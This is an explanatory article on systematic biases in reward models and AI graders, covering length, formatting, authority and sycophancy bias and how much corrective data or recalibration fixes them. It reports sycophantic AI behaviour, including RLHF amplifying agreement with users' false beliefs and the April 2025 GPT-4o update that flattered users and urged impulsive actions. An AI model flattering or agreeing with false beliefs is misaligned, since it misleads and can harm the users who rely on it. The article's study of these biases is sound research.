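# How much corrective data it takes to fix systematic biases in reward models and AI graders

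## What is a systematic bias in a reward model or AI grader?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect the response's quality. An AI grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. Both substitute for human judgement, which is slow and expensive. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They use AI graders mostly to score responses on benchmarks, but also in training.

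A reward model or AI grader has a systematic bias when its mistakes are all in the same direction. For example, a grader biased toward long answers will consistently overrate them, both on essays and on medical questions. Developers try to correct such biases with extra examples, which take time and money, so they need to know how many are enough.

### From preferences to a score

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better; nobody supplies a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gets scores out of these choices by assuming that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

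$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and A should win about 73% of comparisons. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Training adjusts the network until these predicted percentages fit the annotators' choices. If annotators pick one type of answer 60% of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons fix the scores for a prompt only up to a constant, so only the gaps between scores matter. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same choices as well as any other pair with the same gap. A gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer looks the same whether annotators found that answer better or merely longer.

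### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a grader scores answers out of ten and adds half a point to any long answer. Its scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it grades 1,000 long answers that all deserve a 6.0, the average score has a standard error of 1.5/√1000, or about 0.05, so it will almost certainly fall between 6.4 and 6.6. Averaging removes most of the random variation but leaves the half-point bias. A million more scores would only bring the average closer to 6.5.

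Real benchmarks behave like this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a benchmark score into parts:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_a}{m} + \frac{V_r}{mK}\right) + \frac{V_j}{K}\cdot\frac{T-K}{T-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* the number of answers per question, and *K* the number of judges drawn from a panel of *T*. The three terms in the bracket are noise from the questions (*V*<sub>q</sub>), the answers (*V*<sub>a</sub>) and everything left over (*V*<sub>r</sub>), and all three shrink as *n* grows. The last term comes from fixed differences in leniency between judges (*V*<sub>j</sub>) and does not depend on *n*. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. For GPT-5.2's answers, with one judge and one answer per question, they estimated that the three noise terms total about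 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339. With ten times as many questions, the noise total would fall to about 0.0016, but the judge term would stay at 0.339.

Using more judges helps, up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues rotated five judges across the answers, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of resampled runs, against 51% when a single judge scored everything. But rotation cancels only the differences between judges. If all five overrate long answers, the panel average will too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the votes of AI graders on a jury are not independent, so a majority vote does not reliably improve accuracy. Stronger graders were less biased in the same tests, but not neutral. The share of verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped places fell from 32% for a small Qwen model to between 12% and 15% for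 the MiniMax models.

Detecting a bias that the graders in a panel share requires a reference from outside the panel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues for using a set of human-labelled items as this reference, because the correction has no target without them.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a grader biased only when its verdict changes with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays the same. If a grader accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the arithmetic, they class this as a judgement error, a failure of knowledge or reasoning. Such a mistake is not a bias even if the grader repeats it. To separate the two, they measure bias only on pairs that the grader judged correctly to begin with. The distinction matters to anyone buying corrective data, because examples that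 teach a grader to ignore length will not correct its arithmetic.

### Length and sycophancy

Length bias is the best-documented case. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The first is ten words long: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The second makes the same three points in 41 words, using "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles and mentioning cortisol. A model with a length bias scores the second answer higher. The longer answer also adds jargon and a few details, which shows how hard it is to change one feature at a time.

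Sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with the user. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. A sycophantic grader prefers a response that reads "You are absolutely correct" to one that corrects the mistake.

The direction of a bias can differ from model to model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer first with a concise correct answer and then with a wordy correct one. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model chose it more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, which had been trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Because of this kind of overcorrection,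 adding examples against long answers is a bad idea until someone has measured which way the model is biased.

All five models were sycophantic to some degree. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models agreed with the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

### Skew and miscalibration rate

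Bharadwaj and colleagues measure a bias with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of responses that differ, as far as possible, only in the biasing feature. They have a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model has rewritten both responses in the pair, any quirks of its style should appear in both.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated response higher than the other one. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

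Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a model's skew with the human rate on the same pairs rather than with 50%, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a list to a paragraph. A model can match the human rate and still be miscalibrated. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and the model chooses it only in the other 50. Its skew matches the human rate, but its miscalibration rate is 100%. Researchers can measure skew on machine-generated pairs without human labels, but they need human judgments to measure the miscalibration rate. In this study, three people judged each pair, and the models together disagreed with the majority on about 39% of pairs.

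Measuring a bias also takes human-labeled data. Bharadwaj and colleagues had human judgments on 100 pairs per feature, and a percentage based on 100 pairs has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. With a sample that small, a correction that changes the miscalibration rate by three or four points is hard to distinguish from chance.

### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong lean

The bias usually starts in the preference data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets. The imbalance doesn't have to be large to produce a biased reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that always picking the longer answer would identify the preferred one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time on three datasets, not far above chance. Yet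 the scores of reward models trained on those datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, with the strongest correlation on the dataset with the weakest imbalance.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause of this length bias by examining how the reward model trained. On most pairs, the model never became confident either way. Where it did become confident, the longer answer was overwhelmingly the preferred one, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Length is easier to detect than quality, so the model seems to have learned much of what it did from a small set of easy pairs. Balancing the data by length did not reliably fix the bias. In one dataset, it only lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.62. In another, it removed the correlation but left the model at 52.6% accuracy, close to chance.

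Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap in newer data. In a sample from the training set of several widely used reward models, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. On the counterfactual pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the response that exaggerated a feature, while a reward model was more likely to choose it. Averaged across the five features studied, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the model's choices.

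Optimisation then amplifies any bias in the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for agreement with a user's false belief. Under Bradley-Terry, answers that agree get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user exactly when the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement. Idealised RLHF then reweights the probability of each response by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation.

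Suppose annotators prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.41, and the untrained model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time. If the answers don't differ in any other way, the trained model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10, even though the annotators' preference stays at 60%.

The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would not remove the bias, only estimate it more precisely. To test how common the bias is in practice, Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the output more sycophantic on those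 prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

### How few biased examples it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how biases toward bullet lists and bold type arise from training data. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every sample that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. A neutral model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

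| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | – |

The approximate numbers are calculated by treating the percentages as shares of the 71,600 pairs. For lists, the first 100 or so biased pairs moved the win rate by 20 points, and the next 900 moved it by eight. For bold type, the win rate moved little at first, then jumped between 250 and 500 biased pairs. With 200 test pairs, each win rate is accurate to within six or seven points, so the large changes are real but the small ones mean little.

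The bias was easy to inject because the two responses in each added pair differed only in format, and the base data had no formatted examples left to counteract them. A bias that arose naturally, spread over thousands of pairs and mixed with real differences in quality, may be harder to remove with 500 clean examples than this one was to inject. Later training made the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to train chatbots, the chatbots produced more lists and bold type than before, with the largest increase under methods that keep scoring new output during training.

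### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which the company said 500 million people used each week. By 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

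The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed remains an informed guess.

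OpenAI had plenty of data before the launch, and the results looked good in both its offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. But the metrics for such trials included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a bias in the ratings would have made the new model look better in both training and testing. No pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the user metrics were good, a decision it later called wrong.

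### Four kinds of corrective data

Corrective data means examples collected to measure or remove a bias. These examples come in several forms, and "500 examples" means something different for each.

- Anchors are items that both the grader and a trusted reference, usually a person, have scored. The average difference between the two scores estimates the lean, and the estimate sharpens with the square root of the count. If the differences scatter by 1.5 points, 100 anchors locate the lean to within about 0.3 points and 400 to within 0.15. Every anchor costs a human judgement.
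- Counterfactual pairs can come from a language model by the thousand, so a large count is cheap and proves little by itself. If the longer answer in each pair also has more jargon, a thousand pairs give a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.
- Demonstrations are worked examples of good grading that someone puts in the grader's prompt. They leave the model's weights alone and last only as long as the prompt does. Their number is limited by the room in the prompt, and the grader has to process all of them again at every call.
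- New training pairs change the weights, and their effect depends on what else is in the training mix and how long training runs. About 500 pairs were 0.7% of the data in the list experiment. In a short round of fine-tuning on corrective pairs alone, the same 500 would be all of it.

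## What can be corrected with no labels, or only a few in the prompt?

The corrections that need the least data don't change the model's weights. A developer can reword a grader's instructions, put a few worked examples in its prompt, or adjust a reward model's scores after it produces them. These methods need few or no human labels, but each can introduce an error of its own.

### Warning the grader about a bias

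*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of correcting an AI grader through its prompt, neither of which uses labelled examples. In bias-aware prompting, the instructions name and describe a bias and tell the grader to disregard it. In self-debiasing, the grader first gives a verdict under ordinary instructions. In a second call it looks for signs that a named bias influenced the verdict, and in a third it makes a final decision given that critique.

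Yin and colleagues tested three graders for seven biases, with 500 items for each. To test authority bias, they had another model add invented citations to the wrong answers to factual questions. In one item, the right answer says that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%, while the wrong answer says that such phones die and cites an invented 2021 paper as evidence. The test for verbosity, or length bias, used school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of items on which each grader chose the right answer.

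| Bias | Grader | Ordinary prompt | Bias named in prompt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Verbosity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Verbosity | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Verbosity | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

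Naming the bias in the prompt raised accuracy on authority bias by 12 to 24 points. It changed accuracy on verbosity by only about a point, up or down, which could be chance with 500 items. Self-critique reduced Gemma's verbosity bias much more, and it did better than the ordinary prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of grader and bias.

Self-critique was weaker on authority bias because Claude often excused its mistake in the critique. Claude got 106 of the authority items wrong under the ordinary prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and self-critique fixed 28. One of these items asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent, but it also noted that the answer repeating Wakefield's claim addressed the question more directly. It attributed its choice to relevance, found no bias and kept the wrong answer.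 A warning avoids this problem because the grader discounts the citation before choosing an answer, when it has no earlier choice to justify.

The critique prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the ordinary prompt told graders to give no explanation, so some of the benefit might come from the extra reasoning. Claude's results on verbosity suggest that little of it does. When Claude was asked to check for "any systematic bias", with none named, its accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. When the prompt defined all seven biases, accuracy reached 97.8%, close to the 98.6% from a critique aimed at verbosity alone. A developer therefore needs a list of likely biases but doesn't have to know which one is affecting the grader.

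Yin and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter detector that other researchers had trained to spot four of the biases. On the three biases it had not been trained to spot, its feedback lowered the graders' accuracy in five of nine cases, while self-critique raised accuracy in all nine.

In the tests for those three biases, however, the wrong answer always had the citations, the confident tone or the polished formatting. A grader that always chose the plainer answer would score 100%, so tests built this way can't detect overcorrection.

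### When the warning is too strong

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) looked for that error. Its benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, measures how graders react to citations and source labels, and lets graders call a tie.

Some of its pairs contain the same answer twice, once plain and once with source labels added, so a tie is the correct verdict. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the version with source labels 85.8% of the time on one such set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Versions padded with extra words but no source labels lost more than 90% of their comparisons, so length does not explain the preference. Under the strictest instructions, all three graders called a tie every time, so the correction looks perfect on this test alone.

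In another 100 pairs, both answers are correct but the plain one is better supported. In one pair, both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, as the place where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. The plain answer presents evidence about the Mascogos, a community there, and explains their connection to the Black Seminoles. The other has citations but leaves out the connection. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

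Zhao and colleagues then graded these pairs under five increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how often each grader chose the better-supported answer. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
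| Do not prefer an answer just for looking cited | 100.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| Judge correctness first, then support | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 52.0% |

The bottom row is unsurprising because that instruction tells graders to ignore differences in support. The fourth instruction explicitly lets them use the completeness of the support to choose between two correct answers, but Claude still called a tie in more than a quarter of its verdicts. It did so on 42 of the 100 pairs in at least one of the two presentation orders. Human annotators had called a tie on only five of those 42.

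A simple accuracy check would miss this loss, because the commercial graders still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong.

A mild warning may be enough to correct most graders. On 100 further pairs of nearly equal quality, GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse, cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons without a warning. The second instruction in the table cut that rate to zero for all three commercial graders and lowered accuracy by at most three points on the pairs with a real difference in support. But the effect of a warning's wording depends on the grader and the task. With the fourth instruction, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time on 50 financial questions, while DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time.

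Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two calls. The first call reduces both answers to a fixed set of fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, and drops the source labels. The second compares the two sets of fields. The five graders then chose the better-supported answer 96.5% to 100% of the time and never chose the worse one. The two calls together cost five to six times as much as a single-call comparison, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call does some of the grading, because it already lists missing support. The experiment doesn't show how much the second call adds.

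### Four examples in the prompt

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found that four demonstrations in the prompt can give a grader a large bias.

Ahmad and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to grade a model's answers to questions about videos. The grader compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. Its prompt included four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many were marked Yes or No while having it grade the same set of answers. They compared the grader's verdicts with those of two human annotators on 200 answers from each of two datasets, using another AI model to settle disagreements.

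| Verdicts in the four examples | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three Yes examples pushed the acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate. Three No examples hardly moved it.

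Ahmad and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that the grader outputs whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more probable. Extra Yes examples raise the probability of "Yes" for every answer, but a verdict changes only if the two probabilities were already close. If the grader already leans towards acceptance, Yes examples turn many borderline rejections into acceptances, while No examples change few verdicts because they first have to offset that lean.

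This explanation is an interpretation, since Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities, and their results raise a difficulty for it. With balanced examples, the grader accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, so its acceptance rate shows no lean towards Yes. The explanation could still be right if many of the answers it rejected were borderline and few of the ones it accepted were, but only the probabilities could confirm that.

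The evidence for the jump also comes from a single set of Yes-heavy examples, which was reused on both datasets and had a different mix of question types from the other sets. Using only one example in the prompt had a smaller effect in the same direction, with acceptance rates five to seven points higher for a Yes example than for a No example. Nobody has yet tested whether four No examples would lower the rate.

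Balancing the examples prevents the inflation but doesn't make the grader reliable. On NExT-QA, the grader disagreed with the human consensus on 82 of 200 answers with one balanced set and on 69 with the other. These mistakes were split about equally between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so the average was right. With the Yes-heavy set, the grader disagreed on a similar number, 73, but 66 of these were answers it should have rejected.

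The choice of examples matters as well as their balance. With one example in the prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five randomly drawn examples. The model writing the answers also saw the example in those runs, so the spread doesn't come from the grader alone. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws.

### Subtracting the length trend

The methods described so far change what a grader reads. Most reward models take no instructions, but a developer can still correct their scores afterwards. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for length bias without labels.

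They treat the score *r* of an answer *x* as the sum of its true quality *r*\* and a bias *b* that depends only on its length |*x*|:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

The method estimates *b* from how scores rise or fall with length:

1. Collect a batch of answers and record the length and score of each. Nobody has to know which answers are good.
2. For each answer, take the part of the batch closest to it in length and fit a straight line through those scores, giving more weight to the nearest lengths. The height of the line at the answer's own length is its expected score.
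3. Give less weight to answers whose scores are far from the line and fit again. A few rounds of this stop unusual answers from distorting the trend.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual score.

Suppose a 1,800-character answer scores 3.1 and a 600-character answer to the same prompt scores 2.6. If the expected scores at those lengths are 2.9 and 2.0, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.6. The shorter answer now ranks higher because it exceeds the expected score for its length by more.

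Huang and colleagues applied this to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known better answers. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and the benchmark score rose by an average of 2.9 points. They also used corrected scores to choose training data for two chatbots, with two reward models each. In all four cases, the chatbot's win rate, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, was 7 to 10 points higher than with uncorrected scores. In one case, the average answer also shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

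Huang and colleagues repeated the RewardBench test on random subsets, the smallest with 1% of the pairs, or about 60 scored answers. The gains were fairly stable across sizes, and they conclude that a few hundred scored answers are enough. Their method estimates one smooth curve in one variable, so more data soon stops helping. Unlike correction with a probe, it doesn't need access to the model's internal activations, and Huang and colleagues also used it on GPT-4's verdicts.

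Correcting for formatting features such as lists and bold type raised the RewardBench score by 1.9 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two features overlap.

The lines in step 2 are local, so they can follow a bend in the trend. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to learn the whole curve of score against length. In their reward model, scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then flattened and in places dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per word would therefore correct short answers too little or long ones too much.

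Besides adjusting scores, their method retrains the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Training alternates every eight steps between updating the reward model and updating the curve. Fitting the curve requires only lengths and scores, but the retraining used about 30,000 labelled preference pairs.

### When longer answers really are better

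Subtracting the trend is safe only if length and quality are unrelated. Huang and colleagues state the assumption formally. For any two lengths, the true difference in quality between answers of those lengths must average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(x_1) - r^*(x_2) \,\middle|\, |x_1|, |x_2|\right] = 0$$

This is false on some tasks. Suppose an extra 1,000 characters adds 0.5 to an answer's true quality on average, because longer answers cover more of the question, and the reward model wrongly adds another 0.3. Scores then rise by 0.8 for every 1,000 characters, and the method subtracts all of it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two typical answers differ in length by 1,000 characters, people would prefer the longer one 62% of the time. The uncorrected scores imply 69% and the corrected scores imply 50%, so the correction increases the error from seven percentage points to twelve.

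Subtracting three-eighths of the trend would give the right result here, and Huang and colleagues include a setting for the strength of the correction. But you can't tell how much of the trend is bias from unlabelled answers alone, however many you have. You need other information about quality, such as human judgements.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues show the trade-off on real preferences. They split their test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and measured how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

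| Reward model | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The correction made both models better at recognising good short answers and worse at recognising good long ones, with almost no change overall. Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy was never real skill, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% in the first column, though they acknowledge that people often have good reason to want more detail. Their argument is a fair point about how the uncorrected models got their scores, but people did prefer those longer answers, and the corrected models get more of them wrong. Chatbots trained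 with the corrected models did have higher length-adjusted win rates, by about four points for Qwen and two for Gemma.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. On RewardBench, the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time, and 90% of the time on the hardest chat questions, so any method that moves a reward model towards shorter answers will tend to gain points there. Huang and colleagues got their best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated trend, which leaves the models with a slight preference for brevity. Part of the 2.9-point gain may therefore come from the benchmark's imbalance.

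### Procedures borrowed from research on prejudice

Psychologists have tested ways of reducing prejudice in people for decades. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, turned five of these techniques into three-step procedures for language models:

- Stereotype replacement: recognise a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it with a fairer statement.
- Counter-stereotypical imaging: recognise a stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, and fill in details about that person.
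- Individuation: attend to the person instead of the group, gather details about them, and adjust the judgement.
- Perspective taking: adopt the viewpoint of the person being stereotyped, imagine their experience, and use it in the response.
- Positive contact: recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, and set it against the stereotype.

A worked example of counter-stereotypical imaging takes the claim that women are too emotional to lead and cites Jacinda Ardern's calm handling of major crises as prime minister of New Zealand.

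Raj and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model these procedures. In guided self-revision, which needs no training, the model answers a question and then revises its answer by following one of the procedures. In the training version, the model learns from 500 biased statements, each followed by a worked correction written by another language model, mixed with 100 ordinary instruction examples. Training ran for 90 updates of 16 examples each, or about two and a half passes through the data.

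Raj and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks of social bias and compared their methods with eleven earlier debiasing methods. Self-revision alone and self-revision combined with training had the two best average ranks on every model. Training alone reduced bias less, and less consistently. The combination ranked first on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, while self-revision alone ranked first on Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. So on the two larger models, adding training on 500 examples did not improve the rank over a second pass with the right instructions. Every training run used 500 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger set would have done better.

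All five techniques reduced bias by similar amounts, and each differed much less from the others than from the unmodified model. Adding a worked example to the instructions did not consistently help. When Raj and colleagues limited the source material to gender, bias also fell by up to 14.8% on dimensions the material had not covered, such as religion and age. Accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks mostly held up.

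These benchmarks measure social stereotypes in a model's own outputs, such as whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, or treats a nurse as a woman by default. None of them has the model grade another model's answers. The advantage of revision over training may not extend to a grader's preference for long or agreeable answers, because that bias involves no stereotyped statement to recognise and replace.

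## How many human labels does it take to recalibrate a grader's scores?

Developers estimate how much of a grader's preference for some answers is a mistake by comparing its scores with human scores on a shared set of answers, called anchors. They then use the differences to adjust the grader's other scores. How many anchors they need depends on whether they want a correct average or correct individual scores. The theory for averages is older, and much of it comes from medical testing.

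### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader marks every answer as a pass or a fail. Its sensitivity, *q*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its specificity, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If a fraction θ of a model's answers are correct, the grader's average pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the correct answers that pass, and the second is the incorrect ones that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives the true rate:

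$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI graders.

If a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This matches the grader's pass rate, because if 500 of 1,000 answers were correct, it would pass 450 of the correct ones and 150 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

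This grader overrates models whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above 75%, so subtracting ten points from every model's score would not work. A model that is right 90% of the time would get a pass rate of only 84%.

In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Developers estimate them from anchors, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate:

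$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of test answers, *m*<sub>0</sub> the number of anchors that people marked incorrect, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the number they marked correct. A developer can easily make the first term negligible by grading more test answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. In the example, 100 anchors of each kind give a 95% interval of about ±0.09, so the true rate is probably between 41% and 59%. Four times as many labels would halve the interval to ±0.045.

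The denominator is the square of Youden's *J*, which equals *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. A low *J* magnifies every other source of uncertainty, so weak graders need many more anchors.

The paper reports simulations of this same grader with 1,000 test answers and 200 anchors. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true pass rates, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The paper also reports results on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With 10% of the human votes as anchors and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the intervals for six models' win rates ranged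 from about ±9 to ±13 percentage points.

### When the correction beats the raw score

A correction based on very few anchors can be worse than none. The paper gives a condition for the simple case where sensitivity and specificity both equal *q* and half the anchors are of each kind. The raw pass rate is then off by (1 − *q*)(2θ − 1) on average, ignoring the sign. The corrected rate has a small average error too, because it divides by an estimate. That error is the same quantity multiplied by

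$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{2q}{(2q-1)^2}$$

where *m* is the total number of anchors. The correction therefore has the smaller average error once *m* exceeds roughly 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)². For a grader that is right 90% of the time, this is only 3 labels. It rises to 30 at 60% and to 110 at 55%.

These numbers are too low to plan with because they describe the average error over many possible sets of anchors. A developer has only one set, and an estimate from three anchors could be very far from the true rate. A more useful threshold is the number of anchors needed for the typical error of a single corrected estimate to fall below the error of the raw score. The last column of the table gives this number for a model whose true rate is 70%, calculated from the variance formula assuming unlimited test answers.

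| Grader's accuracy (*q*) | Raw pass rate | Labels for a smaller average error | Labels for a smaller typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 3 | about 100 |
| 0.60 | 54% | 30 | about 270 |
| 0.55 | 52% | 110 | about 890 |

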